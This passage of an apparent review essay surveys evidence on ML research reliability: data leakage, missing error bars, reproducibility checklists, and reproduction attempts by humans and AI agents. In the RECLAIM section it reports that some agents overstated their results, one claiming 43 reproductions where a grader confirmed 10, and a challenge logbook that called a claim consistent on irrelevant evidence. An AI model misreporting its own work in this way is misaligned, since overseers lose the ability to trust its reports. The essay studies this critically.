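| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 (53%) |
| Software engineering, 2018 | 58 | 11 (19%) |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 (15%) |

The law review alone accounts for almost a quarter of the 648. Researchers are also more likely to review a field for leakage if they already suspect a problem, so 55% is not a fair estimate for science in general. A leak also doesn't always change the conclusion, since Roth found that some kinds barely affect the score.

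In civil war prediction, data leaks changed the conclusion. Of the 12 papers that met Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, four reported that complex models were much better than logistic regression. All four had leaks. One team, for example, filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan fixed the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. They add that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers, so a text-only audit would have missed them.

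Machine learning research has some protection against this. Many benchmarks come with a fixed test set, and competition organisers keep the test answers hidden, whereas a political scientist usually has the whole dataset from the start and has to split it alone. The protection is incomplete, as the duplicated images in CIFAR-100 show. Even so, the 648 papers aren't evidence about the error rate at NeurIPS or ICLR.

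### Error bars, repeated runs, tests and ablations

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences, all of which introduced tests for language models. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The 16.0% figure is based on the judgement of 29 experts, usually with one expert reading each paper. When two read the same paper, their agreement across all the questions was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Whether a paper has an error bar is easier to judge than most of those questions, so the 16.0% figure is probably more reliable than the overall agreement suggests. Repeated runs of a large model are expensive, but an error bar for the choice of test questions can be calculated from a single run.

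*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. Of these, 126 were about classifying images and 221 about segmentation, which means marking the outline of an organ or tumour. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed the others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested for statistical significance. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same 221 segmentation papers, found that more than half did not assess variability at all and only one gave confidence intervals.

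In the classification papers, the typical lead over the runner-up was one percentage point, and the typical test set had 500 images. A lead that small on so few images could easily be due to chance. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the winning method was not actually better. That probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and it exceeded 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. Supporting a claim of a one-point lead in accuracy would require at least about 4,000 test images, eight times the typical number.

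The team estimated these probabilities without the papers' raw data. The calculation depends on how often two models get the same images right. Papers don't usually report this, so the team used typical values from other datasets, and their conclusions held when they varied those values. A probability above 5% means that the paper gives too little evidence for a claim, not that the claim is false.

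A significance test is not enough either. SMOTE creates artificial examples of a rare class, such as fraudulent payments, so that a model has more of them to learn from. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) covers 71 studies in this area, of which 73% used a significance test. That share rose from 36% before 2010 to 83% since 2021. However, 19 of the 71 studies compared the new method with its rivals one at a time without correcting for the number of comparisons, and only 24 gave standard deviations. The researchers had also chosen their settings on the data they tested on, which creates a bias that a significance test can't remove.

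Publishers very rarely report repeated training runs in model cards, the documents released with a model that describe what it is for and how well it scores. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examines the cards of the 100 most downloaded fine-tuned language models and 200 chosen at random. Fine-tuned models are existing models that someone has trained further for a particular job. Of the cards examined, 73% gave evaluation scores, but only three reported results from more than one training run. Two publishers disclosed that they had released the best of three seeds. Readers can't tell from the other cards how many seeds their publishers tried.

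Good counts of ablations are harder to find. The closest is in *AblationBench* (2025), which reports that 48% of ICLR submissions from 2023 to 2025 had at least one review mentioning ablations. Reviewers may be praising an ablation or asking for a missing one, so the figure could be high whether papers include plenty of ablations or too few.

Authors sometimes promote their method in the section meant for discussing its weaknesses. *What Limits Us?* (2026) examined the limitations sections of about 16,000 papers on language processing and found that 29% stressed how well the model performed. About 41% defended a limitation by pointing to outside constraints or common practice. Some of those defences are surely fair, since copyright law or a small budget can restrict what researchers do.

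### Mistakes that a language model can find

The audits described so far look for missing or unfair evidence. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for plain mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculated tables, and numbers in the text that contradict a figure. It used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to check 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. One copy of the model searched each paper for mistakes, and another removed false alarms. The checker ignored matters of opinion, including whether the experiments were well designed.

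The checker used by Bianchi and colleagues flagged an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. At ICLR, the average rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025. More than half of the flagged mistakes were in the mathematics. NeurIPS began requiring appendices in the main file in 2024, which gave the checker more pages to process, but the average still rose when Bianchi and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the first ten pages.

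The researchers reviewed all 316 possible mistakes that the checker flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Many of the false alarms came from misread symbols, such as a square root lost when software converted the page to text. To measure how much the checker missed, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and it caught 60%. Taken at face value, those rates imply that a 2025 NeurIPS paper has about 8 real mistakes (5.9 × 0.83 / 0.60). This estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

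Most of the mistakes were minor. For example, one paper gave the number of training steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. But the researchers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes, about a third, to be substantive, meaning that they could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. In one paper, a single error in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. In another, a theorem was false, and a reviewer found a counterexample with two points and no links between them. The share of substantive mistakes is probably higher than is typical, because the team chose the 60 papers from those in which the checker had already flagged something potentially serious. Across all the papers, the checker flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in 24% of those at ICLR, 31% at NeurIPS and 36% in the journal.

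The people who verified the mistakes had also built the checker, and they judged each mistake with the checker's explanation in front of them. They measured the checker's accuracy over the whole period rather than year by year, so some of the rise could come from changes in how papers look or how much mathematics they contain. There is also no reason to think most of these mistakes favour the authors, since an error such as a wrong subscript doesn't make a method look better. The mistakes are evidence of hurried checking by authors and reviewers, and are more relevant to error disclosure than to positive-results bias.

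### Underclaiming

Some papers make the technology look worse than it is. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) uses "underclaiming" for scholarly claims implying that the best current systems are much less capable than they are. In 2017, for example, Jia and Liang published a way of altering reading-comprehension questions that fooled programs but not people. The best program they studied scored 39 on the altered questions. By 2019 a newer one scored 69, yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a failing of "current deep learning systems".

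Bowman also criticises how researchers cite adversarial test sets, which people build by collecting examples that a particular model gets wrong. That model would score zero on such a test however capable it was, so a low score shows little about its general ability. Bender and Koller argued that a program trained only on text cannot learn meaning, in the sense of a link between words and the world. Bowman accepts this for some definitions of meaning, but objects when researchers cite it as evidence that language models perform badly at particular tasks.

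Underclaiming, or exaggerating the failings of existing systems, can be another form of positive-results bias. It makes a new method seem more necessary, much as a weak baseline makes it seem more effective. In one of Bowman's examples, a paper used Bender and Koller's argument to motivate a new training technique, although its model still learned from text alone.

Bowman is partly concerned about practical consequences. A company that can see its system working has little reason to believe researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Societies also can't prepare for capable systems if the literature describes weak ones. He says hype remains a problem in research papers as well as in the media. He makes most of his case through examples, but he also made two small counts. The first covered ten randomly chosen papers analysing language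 models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and the median lag was nearly three years. The second, for a conference late that year, found a median lag of two years.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to extract information from 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding and other areas. They compared each tested model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with that of the best model available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, somewhat more than the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Opus 4.5. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

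For most papers, Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume that testing took place about 180 days before publication. In the 746 scored papers that gave a test date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report the date may be more careful, but the larger figure depends a good deal on the 180-day assumption.

Papers also lag behind the release of the models they test. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) reports that the models' median age at publication was 246 days in 2023, 482 in 2024 and 531 in 2026. In medicine, the average lag grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). Some of this growth was inevitable, because chatbots were so new in early 2023 that researchers had few old ones to test.

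A paper that tests an old model doesn't necessarily underclaim, since it may report the result accurately and the result may be favourable. Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions did, but could not confirm this.

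## Before-and-after studies: what reproducibility checklists changed

Audits show how often papers omit information, but not whether the rules meant to fix this have worked. Machine learning conferences have most widely tried the reproducibility checklist, a form on which authors declare what information their paper contains. If checklists work, papers should report more information after a conference introduces one, and the increase should exceed the existing trend.

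### What NeurIPS asks authors to declare

NeurIPS first required a checklist in 2019, alongside a policy encouraging authors to share code and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to 17 items, of which two concerned uncertainty and none concerned limitations. The two on uncertainty were "Clearly defined error bars" and a description of results that included both an average and a measure of variation.

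Pineau and colleagues report that researchers marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions in 2019. Only 9% of submissions listed theory as their main subject, so for at least a quarter of all submissions, researchers working in other areas also marked error bars as not applicable.

NeurIPS (2021) introduced a new checklist with the question "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" The current version has 16 items, including whether the paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other suitable information about statistical significance. To answer "yes", authors need error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests "at least for the experiments that support the main claims". They should also say what kind of variation the error bars capture, such as different random starting points or different splits of the data.

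The guidelines on limitations tell authors to reflect on the scope of their claims, for example when they used only a few datasets or ran the experiment only a few times. They note that authors may fear rejection for being candid, and say that reviewers "will be specifically instructed to not penalize honesty concerning limitations".

### Whether a "no" matters, and who checks the answers

NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but an honest "no" is generally not a reason for rejection. It lists "error bars are not reported because it would be too computationally expensive" as an acceptable justification, and NeurIPS (2022) gave the same example four years ago. The leniency makes sense, because authors would be tempted to answer "yes" falsely if a "no" could get their paper rejected. It also means Nora could leave out her error bars, explain why, and still have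 her paper accepted.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences that used a similar checklist in 2020 and 2021. Papers with more "yes" answers generally had a better chance of acceptance. The item on error bars and other summary statistics was one of three exceptions, as papers that declared them did slightly worse than average. This is only a correlation, and the share of "yes" answers to that item ranged from 23.7% to 51.0% between conferences, probably because the wording changed. Still, the results give no sign that reviewers rewarded papers for reporting uncertainty.

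NeurIPS doesn't assign anyone to verify every answer. The 2026 handbook invites reviewers to use the checklist as a tool, and NeurIPS publishes the final answers with each accepted paper so that readers can check them too. In 2019, about 40% of submissions declared that they included code, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those submissions. The other declarations may still have been true, since a reviewer can easily overlook a file, and Pineau and colleagues list the accuracy of the answers as an open question. Magnusson and colleagues found that papers with "yes" to every item did worse than the trend predicted. They suspect that some of these authors ticked every box just to get through the form.

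Careful readers can disagree about whether a checklist item deserves a "yes". *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, a bachelor's thesis by Wielinga (2026), compared the judgements of five people who applied the checklist to about 80 NeurIPS papers. The five people agreed less on subjective items, such as whether a paper discusses its effects on society.

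Language models could in principle check thousands of papers, but so far they have been easy to fool. NeurIPS (2024) offered authors an AI assistant that compared their checklist answers with their paper. More than 70% of the authors who responded to a survey found it useful, though inaccuracy was their most common complaint. The organisers then had another language model rewrite the authors' justifications without changing the papers, and scores rose on 14 of 15 questions. The assistant accepted an invented description of hardware and a placeholder web address for code.

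Another bachelor's thesis, *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field* (Opritoiu, 2026), found a similar weakness. Opritoiu gave a language model ten papers whose checklists falsely claimed a working link to code, and in eight cases the model took its evidence from the checklist. It still consulted the checklist when told not to trust the authors, and stopped only when the checklist pages were removed.

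### Documentation at five conferences, 2014 to 2024

The largest before-and-after study examines what papers contain rather than what their authors declare. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to read all 56,800 main-conference papers from NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. They excluded theoretical papers, leaving 52,328.

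For each paper, the model recorded whether it included seven things:

- a link to the code
- at least one open dataset
- how the authors split the data
- pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm in near-plain language
- the hardware
- the software, with version numbers
- the set-up of the experiments

| Share of empirical papers | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open data | 68% | 91% |
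| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| All seven items | 0.1% | 1.7% |

These are big improvements, and measurement error is unlikely to explain them. When Coakley and colleagues checked 160 random papers by hand, the model was right about code in 93% of them and hardware in 97.5%, but about the experimental set-up in only 80%. However, a paper can count as having "open data" just by using a well-known public dataset, and the model checked only whether a paper mentions a link to code, not whether the link works.

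Papers with an industry author included about as much documentation as purely academic ones. But industry's share of papers has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that gives them no competitive edge. If so, these papers are weak evidence of how well companies document their unpublished research.

### Did the checklists cause the improvement?

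To find out, Coakley and colleagues fitted one straight line to the years before each conference introduced its checklist and another to the years after. The slope of each line is the average yearly change, in percentage points. NeurIPS was the first of the five to introduce a checklist, so it has the longest "after" period:

| Item at NeurIPS | Yearly change, 2014–2018 | Yearly change, 2019–2024 |
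|---|---|---|
| Open code | +5.04 | +4.91 |
| Open data | +2.77 | +1.60 |
| Data splits | +0.28 | +2.10 |
| Pseudocode | −0.94 | +0.59 |
| Hardware | +0.81 | +11.74 |
| Software versions | 0.00 | +1.64 |
| Experimental set-up | −0.80 | +3.06 |

Code sharing was already rising by five points a year before the checklist, and it continued at almost the same rate. Hardware reporting rose much faster after the checklist than before. Pseudocode is a useful comparison because the NeurIPS checklist did not include it, yet its annual increase still grew by about 1.5 points. The changes for data splits and software versions are barely larger than that, so only hardware, and perhaps the experimental set-up, stand out.

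A checklist may work best for something like hardware, because naming the processor takes one line and can't make a result look worse. Error bars may require more runs and can make an apparent improvement inconclusive. Part of the jump may also come from changes to the NeurIPS paper file. Since 2024 it has had to include any appendices, where authors may well describe their hardware. It now also includes the completed checklist, and a model like the one Opritoiu tested might count an author's "yes" as evidence that the paper reports its hardware. The high accuracy in the hand-checked sample suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

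Seven items at five conferences give 35 before-and-after comparisons. The slope increased in 15 of them, fewer than the 17 or 18 expected by chance. Coakley and colleagues conclude that there is no statistical evidence that checklists sped up the improvement, and that the trend probably reflects a broader move towards open science.

That conclusion is reasonable for code sharing, but the test could easily miss smaller effects. It counts only the direction of each change, so it treats the jump from +0.81 to +11.74 for hardware at NeurIPS the same as a shift from −0.38 to −0.01 for open data at ICLR. Open data had little room left to rise. ICML introduced its checklist in 2023, so its "after" slope is just the difference between two years, and ICLR only invited authors to add a statement. The study also lacks an unaffected comparison group, because many researchers submit to several of these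 conferences and could carry habits from one to another.

Separate lines can also miss a sudden jump in the year a checklist arrives. Pineau and colleagues report that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. But NeurIPS also introduced its code policy that year, and ICML reached 67% in 2019 with a code policy and no checklist. The code policies, or the general trend, seem a more likely cause than the checklist.

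Asking for something specific doesn't always help either. NeurIPS asks authors who release code to include a file listing the other software it needs. *Position: More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) searched the public code behind 2024 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and found such files no more often at NeurIPS than at the other two.

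### Where the 64% reproducibility estimate comes from

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that 64% of empirical papers from 2024 are reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. They count a paper as reproducible if an independent team could follow its documentation and reach the same conclusions, but nobody tried to reproduce the 2024 papers. The share of papers with both code and data is also 64%, but that is a separate calculation.

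The estimate needs two success rates, one for papers with open code and data and one for papers with open data only. Coakley and colleagues took both from an earlier replication study, which succeeded with 6 of 7 papers in the first group (86%) and 5 of 15 in the second (33%). In 2024, 64% of papers belonged to the first group and 27% to the second:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

The remaining 9% had no open data and add nothing to the total, which in effect treats them as irreproducible.

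The rates are based on so few papers that a single result can change the estimate a great deal. If one more of the seven had failed, the first rate would have been 71% and the estimate for 2024 would have been 55%. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 49% to 97% for the first rate and 15% to 58% for the second. Using the lower bounds of both intervals gives an estimate of 35%, and using the upper bounds gives 78%. Coakley and colleagues show an uncertainty band around their estimate and call it "highly uncertain", but the abstract gives 64% without a range.

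The direction of the rise is more certain than its size, because it depends only on papers with code being easier to reproduce than papers without. Even so, the calculation assumes that the reproduction rate for each group stayed the same all decade. In 2014 few authors shared code, and those who did may have been unusually careful. By 2024 most did, and some of the code may be hard to run. Wolter and Veeramacheneni found that 95% of the ICML 2024 code collections had an introductory "readme" file, but only 39.2% had one of the two standard files listing the required software, though some of the others may list it elsewhere.

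### What better documentation leaves out

None of the seven items concerns uncertainty or failed experiments. Nora could satisfy all seven by sharing her code and data and describing her hardware, software and settings, while reporting only her best run and the four datasets on which her method won. Her openness would still be useful, because another team that made the effort to rerun the code with new seeds could discover that the average is below the baseline.

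Coakley and colleagues originally considered 20 items, including whether a paper's result was positive or negative. They developed their method on 400 AAAI and IJCAI papers from 2013 to 2016, in which earlier researchers had labelled 377 results positive and 23 negative. Only 17 of the papers stated a hypothesis and only 4 a prediction. They dropped these items because there were too few examples to test the language model properly, so their study can't show whether negative results became more or less common as documentation improved.

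In natural language processing, Magnusson and colleagues compared authors' checklist answers for accepted papers with a hand check of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist was introduced. Eight of ten items were more common afterwards, including summary statistics such as error bars. But authors' answers probably overstate what the papers contain, and reporting barely changed over the following year. Authors claimed to give summary statistics in only 37.1% of all submissions.

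The current NeurIPS checklist does mention failed experiments, in its item on computing resources. Authors should disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example because of "preliminary or failed experiments that didn't make it into the paper". This disclosure could reveal that Nora ran far more experiments than she reported, but not what happened in them. Registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known, address selective reporting more directly.

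REFORMS, a checklist that Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers published in 2024, goes further on some of these points. It is for scientists who use machine learning to support claims about the world, such as the civil war researchers. To answer its 32 questions, authors have to justify their baselines, explain how they prevented data leakage, and report uncertainty estimates and how they calculated them. Explaining these safeguards against leakage may lead some authors to find a leak before they publish. The checklist won't help with a leak they still don't suspect, because they will sincerely report that there is none.

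## Reproduction attempts: how many published claims hold up

Coakley and colleagues inferred from documentation that 64% of papers from 2024 are reproducible. Other researchers have tried to reproduce published results independently and counted how often they succeeded. Reproducing one paper can take a person more than a week, so studies done by hand have been small or slow. AI agents, in which a language model writes code, runs it and responds to the output, can now attempt thousands of papers in a few weeks, but their failures are harder to interpret.

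### Rebuilding papers by hand

Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher, spent several years rebuilding methods from their published descriptions without using the authors' code. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, he reports that he reproduced 162 of the 255 papers he attempted (63.5%). He counted a paper as reproduced if his version supported at least three quarters of its claims.

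*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) argues that this rate is probably higher than the rate for machine learning as a whole. Raff chose papers relevant to his own software library, so the sample leaned towards statistical methods, and implementing one method gave him practice for the next. The paper also reports that his success rate rose to 84% after he contacted authors. This suggests that many of his failures came from missing details rather than wrong results, although authors whose results hold up may also be more willing to help.

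Gundersen and colleagues selected 30 of the most cited empirical AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22 without contacting the authors. They succeeded with 6 of the 7 papers (86%) that shared code and data, and 5 of the 15 (33%) that shared only data. Coakley and colleagues used these two success rates in their estimate.

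Those counts include partial successes, which required only one matching experiment. Only 5 of the 7 and 1 of the 15 were full successes. The team judged each paper on the experiments it could finish, and it finished all of them for only three papers. For one of the six reproduced papers with code, the team completed one of ten experiments. Of the ten data-only papers that the team couldn't reproduce, five gave different results, two described their methods too vaguely for the team to get any result, and the team ran out of time on the other three.

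With so few papers, even the benefit of sharing code is uncertain. If sharing made no difference, a gap as large as 6 of 7 against 5 of 15 would still occur about 6% of the time. Gundersen and colleagues also cite three studies in which researchers simply ran the original code, with success rates of 25%, 26% and 32%. The 25% came from only eight language-processing papers. In Gundersen and colleagues' own study, data caused more trouble than untidy code. Reproduction failed in all five cases where the online dataset differed from the one in the paper.

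### 2,226 papers in nineteen days

The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Its organisers were Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and alphaXiv, which makes software for reproducing papers. Participants picked an accepted paper, gave it to a coding agent, and published a "logbook" of what the agent ran and found.

*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. At least one claim was verified in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Many other claims remained inconclusive because authors had not released the necessary materials or agents ran only small tests.

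The language model GLM-5.2 judged each claim based on the evidence in the logbook. Hugging Face (2026) gave two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a "toy-scale" reproduction, and none for anything else. The challenge rewarded negative results as well as positive ones, which conferences seldom do, and offered a separate prize for the best falsification. But an inconclusive test earned nothing, so participants had a reason to prefer a definite verdict to admitting that they couldn't tell.

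A toy-scale test uses a fraction of the data, a substitute task or a much weaker model, and can be very weak evidence. One logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, examined a claim that language models able to write the parts of an answer in any order mostly solve problems they could also solve by writing from left to right. The agent gave five maths problems to a different model, which got four right, and recorded the length of the answers. It labelled the test as toy-scale but called the claim "directionally consistent" with the results, although neither the accuracy nor the length has any bearing on the claim.

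The rules also let participants replace a paper's language model with a similar open one and still claim a full reproduction, provided the model wasn't the paper's contribution. This keeps costs down and is a useful test of whether a finding holds more widely, but it doesn't show whether the paper's reported numbers were right.

Abid reports that independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. In a reply to ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, another user recounted the public verdicts and found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. For 142 of ProCreations' 267 falsifications, the judge had accepted another agent's verification of the same claim.

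One of these conflicts concerned a mathematical result claimed to hold for values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested 2/3 and found that the result failed. Another agent tested four values inside the range, saw a miss at 0.66, and attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each one's evidence supported its own conclusion. The leaderboard verdicts therefore apply to the logbooks, and a reader who wants to know whether the paper's result holds has to compare the experiments. In this case, the test at 2/3 is clearly better.

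*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later study of agents as reproducers, reports that the organisers re-verified every claimed falsification. Abid reports that some of these falsifications were wrong. Others exposed real problems, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a training objective that differed between a paper's theory and its code. Some authors have confirmed the findings and begun corrections.

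The 23% figure is sensitive to small error rates in the judging. The challenge covered 35,908 claims, or about 16 per paper and 5 per logbook. The total therefore probably counts a claim again each time another team tested it. If each of 16 independent checks had a 1.6% chance of wrongly ending in "falsified", 23% of papers would have at least one falsified claim even if every claim were true. The confirmed flaws show that some claims were false, but the true share of papers with errors could be lower than 23%. It could also be higher, because some counterexamples appeared only in long experiments and shorter tests missed them.

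Success also varied by participant and by paper. The top two participants verified 91% and 83% of the claims they tested, while about half of all the papers had no verified claims.

A separate project tested papers from the same conference and got worse results. SAI, co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, reviewed all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had selected for talks, fewer than 1% of submissions. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions. Only 34 papers had more than 40% of their claims reproduced, and only 8 had more than 80%. The obstacles included missing files, broken software, public models that had gone offline, and results that didn't match.

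SAI put the median cost of fully reproducing one of these papers at about $8,900, and 17 papers would have cost more than $100,000 each. But Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered the first 750 participants only $20 each in computing credit, so it isn't surprising that many agents ran small tests.

### Four agents on the same hundred papers

RECLAIM is more tightly controlled. Salunkhe and colleagues chose one number from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers before any agent started. The number came from the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's central claim. An agent succeeded if it ran the experiment itself and reproduced the number within a set tolerance.

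The papers fall into three tiers, according to what their authors released:

| Tier | Released by the authors | Left for the agent to do | Papers | Best agent's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 34 | 41% |
| Retrain | Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 33 | 27% |
| Reimplement | No code, but the data are public | Write the code, then do all of the above | 33 | 15% |

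Four agents each tried once to reproduce every paper. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model that wasn't among the four, graded the attempts by tracing each number back to the run that produced it. An agent that copied the number from the paper scored zero. Human graders, who didn't see the model's scores, mostly agreed with it about which attempts had succeeded (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

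The independent grading mattered because the agents judged their own work poorly. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, but the grader confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, and the grader credited it with 27.

RECLAIM measures agents as well as papers. DeepSeek reproduced 27 of the 100 papers and MiniMax reproduced 10 of the same 100, so apart from some luck, the gap must come from the agents. Every agent failed on most papers, even when Salunkhe and colleagues had checked that the authors had released everything. The failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent rebuilt a method without comparing any part of it with the paper's figures, a check a careful researcher would have made.

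Better agents would probably raise these rates without any change in the papers. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so their results don't show what the strongest models can do. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) reports that an agent built on a fairly small model and trained for replication beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not trained on. On CORE-Bench, an older benchmark that includes only papers whose code is known to work, recent models succeed nearly every time.

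The results also depend on the papers, and all four agents did worst when there was no code. DeepSeek's rate fell from 41% in the Run tier to 27% in Retrain and 12% in Reimplement. Chance could explain the drop from Run to Retrain, but it would not easily explain the drop from Run to Reimplement. The "best" rates are also biased slightly upward, because the best agent in each tier was picked after the results were in. In the Reimplement tier, for example, the best rate of 15% belongs to Muse Spark 1.2, which reproduced five papers to DeepSeek's four.

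Another 76 attempts followed the paper's method faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. No human tried the same experiments on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was a subtle mistake by the agent, a different seed, different hardware or an error in the paper. Counting all 76 as successes would raise the overall rate from 18% to 37%.

### What a failed attempt shows

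The less often a person or agent reproduces sound results, the less their failure to reproduce a particular result counts against it. Suppose 80% of published results are sound, meaning that a competent team could reproduce them. An agent reproduces 40% of the sound results and, through luck or lenient grading, 5% of the unsound ones. A failure by this agent lowers the chance that a result is sound only from 80% to 72%, while a success raises it to 97%.

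Suppose a specialist team reproduces 90% of sound results. When that team fails, the chance that the result is sound drops to 30%. Its failure is much stronger evidence against the result than a mediocre agent's would be, so to interpret a study's failure rate, readers also need to know how often its reproducers succeed on sound results. Several failures by agents are stronger evidence than one, but weaker than the same number of independent failures, because agents built on similar models may make the same mistake.

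Readers can verify some reported failures without relying on the skill of whoever reported them. A theorem stated for every value up to and including 2/3 is wrong if it fails at 2/3, and anyone can check the calculation. Anyone can also check a bug traced to a specific line of code. But when a report gives only a different score, such as 74 instead of 79, either side may have made a mistake. The most useful reproduction reports therefore identify where the disagreement arises.

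People still reproduce published work, but more slowly and in smaller numbers. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an annual event and now an official NeurIPS track, accepted 16 papers this year. It asks authors to repeat an experiment and also test whether the finding generalises.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

| Study | Sample | Method | Criterion for success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
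| Raff in The Gradient | 255 papers, mostly on statistical methods | One researcher, without the authors' code | At least 75% of claims supported | 64% |
| Gundersen and colleagues, code and data shared | 7 highly cited papers | Small team, up to 40 hours each | At least one experiment agrees | 86% |
| Gundersen and colleagues, only data shared | 15 highly cited papers | Small team, up to 40 hours each | At least one experiment agrees | 33% |
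| ICML challenge, reported by Abid | 2,226 accepted papers | Participants' agents and an automated judge | At least one claim verified | 51% |
| ICML challenge, reported by Abid | 2,226 accepted papers | Participants' agents and an automated judge | Paper fully reproduced | 12% |
| SAI, reported by 虎嗅网 | 105 papers selected for talks | SAI ran the experiments and compared results | More than 80% of claims reproduced | 8% |
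| Salunkhe and colleagues | 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers in three tiers | Best of four agents in each tier, one attempt per paper | One chosen number within tolerance | 41%, 27% and 15% |

Averaging these rates would not give a meaningful estimate, because the studies count success differently. The ICML challenge alone gives 51% or 12% for the same papers, depending on whether one verified claim is enough to count a paper as reproduced. Requiring one matching experiment also favours long papers, which offer more chances to succeed, while requiring 80% of claims to be reproduced penalises them.

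Neither Raff nor the agents in RECLAIM's Reimplement tier used the original code, but Raff's reproduction rate was 64% and the agents' was 15%. Raff was an expert who had years to work and could ask authors for help, while the agents' attempts cost about $12 each. His papers were also older and tended to use methods he knew well. The lower rate is therefore not evidence that research became less reliable between the two studies.

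The share of results that reproduce can also depend on which data the attempt starts from. In psychology, *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) found that 58% of articles were fully reproducible from the authors' final dataset but only 28% from the raw data. Machine learning benchmarks usually come already cleaned, so this problem is rarer there, but reproductions also seldom test how the data was prepared.

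A single study can still support comparisons between its own groups. Salunkhe and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of papers from each tier, although at NeurIPS the Retrain tier is more than three times as common as the Reimplement tier. Reweighting DeepSeek's results to match the conference gives a rate of about 30%, which is a reasonable estimate of how DeepSeek would do on papers whose experiments fit the computing limit. The share of those papers that are correct could be much higher, because DeepSeek fails on many correct ones, or somewhat lower, because some wrong results reproduce perfectly.

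### Exact reproduction of a misleading result

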